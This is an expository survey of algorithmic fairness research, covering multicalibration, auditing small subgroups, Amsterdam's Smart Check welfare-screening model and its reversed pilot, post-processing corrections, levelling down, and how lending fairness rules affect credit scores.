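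Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible subgroup, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues calibrate only for subgroups that are large enough to measure and that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as those defined by any combination of four traits.

The method corrects an existing score step by step. Suppose 400 loan applicants have a score of 50% and 200 of them repay, so the score is accurate for the group as a whole. The 400 include 100 parents, of whom 70 repay, and 300 other people, of whom 130 repay. The program compares scores with outcomes in each subgroup, finds that the parents' scores are 20 points too low, and raises them to 70%. It then checks every subgroup again, because one correction can expose or create an error elsewhere. Here it would lower the other applicants' scores to about 43%, and if most of the parents were women, it might have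 to adjust women's scores as well. It stops when no subgroup in the collection is off by more than the tolerance.

The process has to end, because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. If a correction moves a share $q$ of the population by the full size of their average error, $e$, the mean squared error of the scores falls by

$$q\,e^2$$

Each correction lowers the mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections of a given size are possible. Because the corrections reduce error, multicalibration need not conflict with accuracy, whereas requiring equal error rates often does. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated score can have a mean squared error less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best model in a comparison set, where $\alpha$ is the calibration tolerance. This guarantee is loose, since a tolerance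 of one percentage point allows an increase of up to 0.06, while giving everyone a score of 50% would produce an error of at most 0.25.

Precision for small subgroups requires a lot of data. In the proof, halving the size of the smallest protected subgroup multiplies the number of records needed by almost three, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Adding more subgroups increases the number much less, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups.

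Multicalibration does not equalise error rates between groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that sometimes they should not be equalised. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic disorders should study both populations closely enough to be accurate in each, even if this produces more false positives among Ashkenazi customers. Lowering their scores to equalise the errors would give them less accurate information about their risk.

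The method also calibrates predictions to the recorded outcome, whether or not that is the right one to predict, so a multicalibrated version of the hospital score would still have predicted spending instead of illness. And it cannot distinguish capable members of a community from the rest if the data contain nothing about them except where they live.

### Tests of multicalibration on real data

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration methods more than 45,000 times on nine data sets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups, such as Black women or married people over 60. They judged a model by the calibration error of its worst subgroup, roughly the average distance between scores and outcomes in that subgroup. The table compares Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method with isotonic regression, an older technique that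 adjusts everyone's scores along a single curve, regardless of subgroup.

| Model and data | No correction | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Language model, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

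Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated for subgroups too. On most of the tabular data sets, correcting such models brought no significant benefit. For the neural network in the first row, multicalibration increased the worst subgroup's error and lowered accuracy from 86% to 84%. Multicalibration greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple method that tends to give overconfident scores, but isotonic regression achieved most of the same gain.

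The benefits were more consistent for images and text, where multicalibration helped in five of six experiments. On one set of medical images, it reduced the worst subgroup's error from 0.07 to 0.02. It also clearly helped on US mortgage records, but the best result for subgroups there required reserving 40% of the training data for the corrections, which lowered accuracy by about 2%. Hansen and colleagues repeated the tabular tests with a second set of subgroups and reached largely the same conclusions.

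Despite these results, ordinary models may still serve some subgroups poorly. The uncorrected neural network in the first row had an overall calibration error of 0.024, but the error for its worst subgroup was more than three times as large. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) likewise found that, in most cases, checking subgroups revealed errors that checking the whole population had missed. Part of the gap between the overall error and the worst subgroup's may be noise, because the worst of 20 estimates will look bad even if the score is equally good for everyone.

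In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's system, the widest application of the idea they know of. They report that engineers often struggled to say which subgroups to protect, and that changes in law or policy could alter the list. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It uses decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the model is wrong, corrects those errors, and repeats until the results on separate data stop improving.

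Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In 24 of 27 live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores along one curve. Across more than 120 models, it reduced overall calibration error in 86%. This is good evidence that multicalibration can work at scale without harming performance. But the figures describe whole models, so they do not show which subgroups gained or whether any lost.

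### Too few people to measure

A small subgroup can have a large gap purely by chance. Suppose an employer selects 50% of a large pool of applicants but only six of the 20 Native American women in it. The women's selection rate is 30%, but the usual 95% margin of error runs from about 10% to 50%, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 40 points. If the employer had selected 60 of 200, the rate would still be 30%, but the gap would be at least 14 points after allowing for chance.

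*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds a measure on this difference. For each subgroup, its "significant excess" is the part of the gap that sampling error cannot plausibly explain:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ |\text{gap}| - \text{margin of error})$$

The excess is zero for the 20 women and 14 points for the 200. It would be more than 40 points for the excluded 1% in the earlier example, so this measure detects a disparity that weighting by size misses.

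*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also warns that existing training methods penalise every observed gap, including those that are only noise. Removing these noise gaps can make a model less accurate, even though they would not recur in new data. The paper's training method weakens the penalty when the evidence for a gap is weak. In tests with many small subgroups, it balanced fairness and accuracy better than the methods it was compared with.

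This caution makes real gaps in small subgroups easier to miss. An excess of zero does not show that the employer treated the 20 women fairly, because the best single estimate of their gap is still 20 points. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. Among 1,000 subgroups with no real gaps, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 50. Auditors can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each subgroup, but they will then miss more of the real gaps in small ones. They also cannot always rely on the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes it as unreliable for extremely small samples.

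The same choice arises when measuring multicalibration. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a measure weighted by subgroup size can be small even when a small subgroup's error is large, so it also reports a version that divides by subgroup size. But dividing by size magnifies chance errors, and *Measuring multi-calibration* found that measures with no adjustment for noise consisted mostly of noise. Tax and colleagues use separate scales for the size of an error and the strength of the evidence for it. An error of five percentage points could be 20 times its expected random variation in one model and only twice in another. Reporting both would show readers when a small subgroup has a worrying gap but too little data to confirm it.

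### Which subgroups to compare

More data would not settle which subgroups deserve protection. The law usually starts from a list of traits, and omitting a trait can leave subgroups defined by it unprotected. Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's rules on hate speech, which in 2017 protected any combination of listed traits, such as race and sex. Black women therefore counted as a protected group, but Black children did not, because age was not on the list.

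Multicalibration can cover groups not named in any law, such as parents or tenants, without singling anyone out by race, but only if the data show who belongs to them. For example, capable parents who failed a college's evening entrance test would benefit only if the application form included a question about children.

Some subgroups that a computer can find mean little to the people in them. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues defined subgroups by adding up weighted features and applying a cut-off. Such a rule might group communities by a combination of racial make-up, income and the composition of the police force. It can detect a gap that ordinary categories miss, but the people in the subgroup may not know they belong to it, which makes it hard for them to complain. A gap between arbitrary groups may also have no social meaning. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*,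 grouped people by the first letter of their names and found that a face recognition system's accuracy ranged from 83% to 90% across the groups.

In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) compare the groups defined by every combination of the sensitive traits that an auditor selects. They warn against the common practice of comparing one group with everyone else. If three groups of equal size have selection rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, this comparison shows no gap for the middle group, because the other two average 50%, even though its rate differs from each of theirs by 20 percentage points.

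Merging outcomes can also hide differences. Suppose a bank offers cheap loans to 40% of one group and expensive loans to 20%, while for another group the figures are 10% and 50%. The bank refuses 40% of each group, so an audit of refusals would show no difference, although the first group is four times as likely to get a cheap loan.

Another approach condenses all the combinations into one number. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's traits reveals about the decision. In the gerrymandering example, an applicant's sex or race alone reveals nothing, but the two together reveal the decision completely, which amounts to one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The single number avoids thousands of pairwise comparisons, but because it is an average over people, completely excluding a subgroup that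 makes up 1% of the population would add only about 0.01 bits.

The method also needs enough examples of every subgroup. In one of Monnier and colleagues' image collections, other women outnumbered women labelled "chubby" by hundreds to one. In their test on income records, the researchers reduced race to white and non-white, which hides any differences among non-white groups.

Dividing people into smaller groups does not always make a comparison fairer. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a case where the strongest students of one population apply to study engineering and the strongest of another apply to study business. A university might treat the two populations equally overall and still admit them at different rates in each subject. Forcing the rates to match within each subject would turn away well-qualified applicants from both populations. An auditor who found the gaps would need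 to know why students chose their subjects before deciding whether anyone was treated unfairly.

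## What happened to subgroups when a definition was enforced

Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications, found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, and corrected it. The correction nearly closed that gap but widened the one between parents and other applicants. In a trial on new applications, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, reversing the first results. Researchers have tested many similar corrections on stored data, but few institutions have let outsiders follow such an attempt so closely.

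### Amsterdam's first model

City officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over from caseworkers in deciding which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and applicants may wait longer for money. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. It did not use sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

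Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an audit by that newsroom, which investigates welfare algorithms across Europe. The first model gave these results:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
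| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The fourth was worse for Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. COMPAS produced the same pattern for Black and white defendants.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the share wrongly flagged yields each group's base rate:

$$\text{base rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{share wrongly flagged}}{\text{FPR}}$$

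This gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Both figures are far higher than in ordinary screening, where caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. They are closer to the share in the training data, where more than half of the files were labelled "investigation worthy". That label recorded a caseworker's judgement, and the city admitted the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, their bias would explain part of the 13-point difference.

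The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw this as a measure of the model's efficiency rather than of its effect on vulnerable groups. The chosen measure is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an auditor needs to check only the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing which of the people it did not flag had done nothing wrong.

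The weakness of equalizing the share of all group members wrongly flagged is that innocent people in a group with a higher base rate are still more likely to be flagged, because they make up a smaller part of their group. If the city had cut the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. If the correct flags had stayed the same, the gap in false discovery rates would have doubled from 6 points to 12.

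Lighthouse Reports found that this last gap grew substantially after the city's correction. It calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which overstates the impossibility theorems, since better predictions can improve several measures at once. But the city added no information to the model and only changed how the model used the information it had.

### A correction that left parents worse off

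The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as Western nationals. The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past files counted more than others. Files that had warranted investigation counted less if the applicant was non-Western and more if the applicant was Western. The city did the reverse for files that had not warranted investigation.

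Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western files are investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as 50/60 of a file and each of the other 40 non-Western files counts as 50/40, the weighted share of investigation-worthy files is 50%. For Western files, weights of 50/40 for the investigation-worthy files and 50/60 for the rest also give 50%. A model trained on the weighted data no longer learns to predict investigation-worthiness from nationality, or from anything that is only a proxy for it. The method suits someone who believes that the groups are equally likely to make mistakes ("we're all equal", or WAE), or who wants to treat them as if they were.

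In the city's tests, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. The city did not try to correct any other gap. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference grew after the reweighting. This may be because the model came to rely more on facts that are common among parents, but the published results cannot confirm it.

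Nobody at the city had noticed, because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. A spokesperson confirmed this after the Pulitzer Center published *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by Lighthouse Reports and two partner news organisations.

The audit compares applicants by sex, age, nationality and parenthood, one trait at a time. It therefore cannot show how the model treated migrant mothers, for example, and fairness gerrymandering could have gone undetected. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment for women with a migration background.

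### The pilot and its reversal

Before the pilot, the city stated in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch national than anyone else. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved an investigation.

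A threshold set too low explains some of this. More than half of the files used to train the model were worth investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags, but the low one does not by itself explain why they fell more heavily on Dutch nationals.

The correction may also have been too strong for the new applicants. The training files came from people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. If nationality was more closely linked to mistakes among those people than among applicants in general, reweighting would have corrected for a difference that was smaller or absent in the pilot. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) shows this problem using artificial data. When the link between group and outcome was only a tenth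 as strong in the test data as in training, a standard method left an unfairness score of 0.108. Adjusting the training data for the change before applying the method reduced the score to 0.003.

This would explain the reversal by nationality better than the reversal by sex. The first model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men, and the city had not reweighted the data by sex.

Chance could have contributed to both reversals. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. If wrongful flags were twice as common, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

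The investigators who decided which flags were wrongful may also have affected the result, because they may not have applied the same standard to every group. When the city tested its own caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same pattern as in the pilot.

The pilot is good evidence that a correction can work on old cases and fail on new ones, but weaker evidence that Smart Check would have kept treating women and Dutch nationals worse. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model.

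Because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, city staff ran the journalists' audit tests and returned only totals. They could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's own bias report. Lighthouse Reports found the differences too small to change its conclusions and saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

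Sources disagree about when the project ended. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved it in autumn 2024, but the newsroom's account of its methods says late November 2023. The November date is almost certainly right, because the Pulitzer Center article describes the council meeting that month at which Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot. The Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the model's end date, which probably refers to its last use.

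After stopping the pilot, the city went back to the caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, so applicants were still not treated equally. The city's Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, had opposed Smart Check from the start, but it did not defend the caseworkers. It thought screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and no choice of fairness measure would have answered that objection.

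### Results that change with the data split

Amsterdam's trouble in reproducing its test data matters because splitting the same records differently can change whether a model appears fair. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, using four published correction methods and five data sets, including ProPublica's COMPAS records. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten different splits.

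No method was best on every data set, and each method's fairness varied widely from one train-test split to another. Even a method that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on average could vary too much for an institution using it once to rely on the result. The smallest data set, from the firefighters' exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, had 118 people, so each test set had about 39. Changing the decision for one or two people in a group could noticeably alter the group's selection rate.

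Friedler and colleagues also used the methods to correct for race and sex together in a set of income records. The ratio of selection rates was usually between the ratios for race alone and sex alone. With one method, however, the results for the combination varied much more than those for either trait alone, as one would expect with smaller groups.

Some methods accept only two groups, so the researchers also tried merging everyone who was not white into a single category. In one family of models, merging consistently increased accuracy, perhaps because the larger group gave the method more data. A developer who judged models by accuracy would have a reason to merge groups, even though merging hides differences between them.

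Although the definitions can conflict in theory, many of the study's measures rose and fell together across its five data sets, so a method designed for one often did well on another. The clearest exception was a trade-off between finding the people who have the outcome and being equally reliable about those predicted not to have it.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, asked how much the training data affect the decision about each person. They trained 101 models of the same type on random resamples of the same records and compared their predictions. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models flag someone and $B_0$ do not, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about that person is

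$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they are evenly split. With 101 models, a value of about 0.7 means that 19 disagree with the other 82. For about half of the defendants in the COMPAS data, self-consistency was below 0.7. For almost a quarter it was close to 0.5, so whether a model flagged them depended on which records were in its training sample. Gaps in error rates between racial groups were small on average, and predictions for Black and white defendants were about equally unstable. In the income data, predictions were less stable for men than for women.

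After allowing for this instability, Cooper and colleagues found that models trained on most of the standard data sets had nearly equal error rates across groups before any correction. Some published improvements may therefore have removed gaps that would not have appeared with a different training sample. This result does not show that COMPAS is fair, because the researchers trained their own models on the COMPAS records and did not test Northpointe's scores.

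Small groups make fairness audits less reliable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) audited models on the COMPAS and income data over 20 random splits. For one small group, a rule that reported any gap above a fixed size found a violation in roughly half of the splits. A method that accounted for sample size found insufficient evidence of a violation in every split. This method was more consistent, but it can miss a real gap.

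### Eight evaluations of one correction

A correction can help one model and harm another, even on the same data. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a tool from Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit, that applies Hardt and colleagues' method of setting separate thresholds for each group. Narla tested two or three models on each data set, covering courts, income, law school, two kinds of lending, healthcare and secondary education. The table shows how the largest gap in selection rates changed when the tool was set to demographic parity.

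| Gap before the correction | Models tested | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The largest improvements came from models that used law school records to predict who would pass the bar exam. One model's racial gap fell from 35 points to 3. But two of the eight evaluations use these records, and counting only one of them changes the tally from nine of 14 to either six of 11 or seven of 12, depending on which is kept.

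The tool could also help several groups at once. Narla applied equalized odds to a model that predicted income from US census records. Before the change, the model predicted the favourable outcome for Black respondents at 72% of the rate for white respondents, and afterwards at 83%. The ratio to the white rate rose from 61% to parity for American Indian respondents and from 70% to 92% for multiracial respondents.

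Four of the five failures among the models with large gaps came from very small groups. The tool usually measures the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, however few people those groups contain. The COMPAS test data had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The prediction for that one person sets the group's rate at either 0% or 100%, which can determine the model's gap.

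When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the correction narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 models. For one COMPAS model, the gap had appeared to grow from 55 to 71 points, but with the small groups excluded it shrank from 39 to 19. The second result is a better estimate of the tool's effect on the larger groups, but it does not cover the eight defendants left out. An institution that adopted the same minimum size could treat them badly without failing an audit.

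The remaining failure occurred because a random forest had almost memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records did not suit new people. They widened a gap of 24 points to 36, whereas thresholds chosen on separate records reduced it from 24 to less than one.

Little evidence supports the finding that corrections harm models that are already nearly fair. Of the three gaps that widened, one grew by only a tenth of a percentage point. The other two were in agricultural lending, where the groups were types of business, such as partnerships and corporations, rather than people. Testing a model before correcting it is sensible, but these cases cannot establish 5 points as the level below which a correction does harm.

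The consumer lending result shows why the difference between groups' rates is not enough to describe what happened. Before the correction, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, although the poorest quarter had defaulted only 1.4 times as often in the records. The model was far from fair by the ratio of predicted rates but nearly fair by the difference, which was only about two percentage points because the model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers in every quarter.

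The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity, but it did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, although only 20% of all borrowers had defaulted. If a lender refused everyone predicted to default, poor borrowers would be refused about as often as rich ones, but far more often than before the correction.

Demographic parity may not have caused all of that increase. The original model used an ordinary 50% cut-off, while the corrected one used cut-offs chosen to give equal weight to finding defaulters and finding people who repay. That change alone would lead a model to predict more defaults. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

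### How often the measures disagree

Alsayed tried to express disagreement between fairness measures, like that over Amsterdam's first model, as a single index. The study used face recognition models and the groups based on people's initials. The index compares each pair of measures by the values they give each group and by how they rank the groups, then averages the results. Zero means complete agreement. One model scored between 1.10 and 1.14 and another between 0.99 and 1.05, which the paper interprets as substantial disagreement.

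The paper's own example does not support that reading. At the threshold it reports in detail, all three measures put the four groups in the same order:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| C | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| D | 83% | 10% | 6% |

Group A does best on every measure and group D does worst. Higher accuracy is better and higher error rates are worse, but the published formula does not reverse either scale to make them match. Applied literally to this table, it gives an index of about 0.91, as if accuracy and the error rates ranked the groups in opposite orders. Replacing accuracy with the share of mistakes reduces the index to about 0.02, so the high scores may come largely from the formula.

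Narla's results are better evidence that the choice of measure matters. On a model of student performance, the tool cut the gap in error rates by 64% when it enforced equalized odds, but cut the gap in selection rates by only 9% when it enforced demographic parity. On a model of healthcare use, it cut the gap in error rates by 12% and the gap in selection rates by 81%. An institution that tested only one definition could dismiss the tool in one case and recommend it in the other.

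### Levelling down

All these comparisons measure a correction's success mainly by whether it narrows a gap. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that a gap can close because the better-off group does worse. They call this "levelling down", and also use the term when every group ends up worse off.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose that 100 patients of each race will develop the disease, and that the system identifies 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white ones. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the system finds 70, then stops because it decides that a lower threshold would send too many healthy people for scans. It could still achieve equal opportunity, with both rates at 70%, by making the system miss ten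 more white patients. Those ten would lose an early warning, and no Black patient would gain one.

Software that enforces equal opportunity can automatically lower one group's detection rate to match the other's, which no hospital would be likely to choose openly. Equal opportunity requires the two rates to match but doesn't specify how high they should be, so the software settles on the matching rate that gives the most accurate predictions overall. Changing the least certain decisions sacrifices the least accuracy, and since both groups contain some of those, decisions can change in both.

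Suppose that moving one group's rate by $x$ points adds $x^2$ mistakes, because each further point changes predictions that were more likely to be right. Closing a ten-point gap by raising only the lower rate adds 100 mistakes. Raising the lower rate by five points and lowering the higher one by five adds 25 mistakes in each group, or 50 in total. A program designed only to equalize the rates and maximize overall accuracy will therefore use the second method.

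Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples from Fairlearn and IBM's fairness toolkit, after letting the Fairlearn model grow more complex. On income and credit records, the software raised the disadvantaged group's results and lowered the advantaged group's. The tests did not limit the number of favourable predictions, so the software could have raised one group without lowering the other, though it would have lost more accuracy.

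The paper cites research on image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in detection rates between groups but lowered the average rate for every group. The developers of these methods had not used separate data to measure error rates, and the models had probably just become worse in general. Someone who saw only the gap would have counted this as progress. Publishing each group's rate before and after the correction would show the decline.

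Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses for one group that do nothing for the other. They exclude cases where one group can gain only if another loses, which are common when resources are limited. If a clinic can scan only 200 people, for example, an extra place for a Black patient means one fewer for somebody else. The argument is therefore stronger for diagnosis than for university places or jobs.

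Another reply is that equality at a lower level puts pressure on institutions to improve. If a hospital may keep its good results for white patients, it has less reason to pay for better data on Black patients. Hardt and colleagues valued the incentive to collect better data. This argument could justify some temporary losses when the stakes are low and the institution bears them, but it is much harder to accept when patients have their cancer found late.

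Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, even if removing it benefits nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues answer that how well people fare also matters in most theories of justice, including many egalitarian ones. They add that withholding good care from one group can damage solidarity and stigmatise the group it is meant to help.

One proposal, "levelling up", sets minimum rates for every group. The hospital would have to detect at least, say, 80% of future cancers in each group, and could then maximise accuracy within that limit. Black patients would gain ten more early warnings than under the compromise at 70%, but more healthy Black patients would have unnecessary scans. A gap between groups could also remain, since detecting 80% of cases in one group and 95% in the other would satisfy the rule. Someone still has to set the minimum and decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

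For a system like Amsterdam's, the equivalent would be a limit on the share of any group that the model may wrongly flag. The city could meet it by raising the threshold for flagging, so that fewer people in every group would be investigated needlessly. But more mistakes would go undetected, and some of them could later leave people with debts to repay.

### Loans that lower a group's credit scores

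A higher rate is not always better for the people concerned, although levelling up assumes it is. A loan, for example, helps a borrower who repays it but can harm one who does not. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) examined how a fairness rule affects a group's credit scores after the bank makes its loans.

Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of a group with credit score $x$, $\tau(x)$ the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and $\Delta(x)$ the average change in the score of a person who gets a loan. The change in the group's average score is then

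$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default. The expected change for someone who repays with probability $\rho$ is $75\rho - 150(1-\rho)$, which is positive only if $\rho$ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs $\rho$ to be above 80%. Without a fairness constraint, such a bank therefore lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise, so its loans raise each group's average score.

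Suppose a minority group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 600 have a 40% chance. Their expected changes in score are +52.5, +7.5 and −60, respectively. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Share of the group receiving loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20%, the bank's most profitable choice | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
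| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −6 |

A rule that made the bank lend to 40% of the group instead of 20% would help the group, but one that made it lend to 70% would harm it. Demographic parity could lead to either result. For example, 70% of the majority might have a 90% chance of repaying, while the rest are poor risks. If the majority is more than four times as large as the minority, the bank makes more money by lending to 70% of both groups than by turning away good customers in the majority. It accepts the losses on its minority borrowers, and their scores fall. In this model, smaller groups are more exposed to this harm.

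Liu and colleagues then ran a simulation with the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, treating 18% of the population as Black and 82% as white. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as the profit-maximising policy did. When the bank lost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered the average, and the fairness rules could do more good because a bank without them was so cautious.

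Equal opportunity is not always the safer rule, because it too can lead a bank to lend too much, and sometimes it leads a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would have without any rule. Lending can fall in this way when scores vary widely within the group. If most of the group's likely repayers have excellent scores, the bank may already approve a larger share of them than of likely repayers in the other group. Equalising the two shares could then mean refusing some likely repayers the bank would otherwise have approved.

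The case for fairness rules is stronger when the bank underestimates a group's chance of repaying. If it believes that minority applicants have a 70% chance when the true figure is 90%, it refuses people who would benefit from a loan, and pushing it to lend more corrects part of that mistake. The harm in the table arises because the bank's estimates are accurate, so whether parity helps or harms a group depends partly on the quality of the records behind those estimates.

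The results also depend on what counts as a benefit. The model leaves a person's score unchanged after a refusal and does not count the value of whatever the loan paid for, such as a home or a course. It covers one round of lending, with gains and losses that the researchers chose, and does not describe what happened to any real bank's customers.

An average can also hide opposite effects within the group. At a lending rate of 70% in the example, the 200 safest borrowers still expect to gain 52.5 points each, while the 300 riskiest expect to lose 60 each. If most of the riskiest were young, parity between the races would have harmed mostly young members of the minority.

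Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank choose what share of each group to lend to so that the disadvantaged group's average score rises as much as possible, within a limited loss of profit. In their example, the bank would lend to 40% of the minority, twice as many as it would otherwise choose, and stop before reaching people whom a loan would probably harm. The bank would have to predict how a loan would affect each borrower, as well as who will repay.
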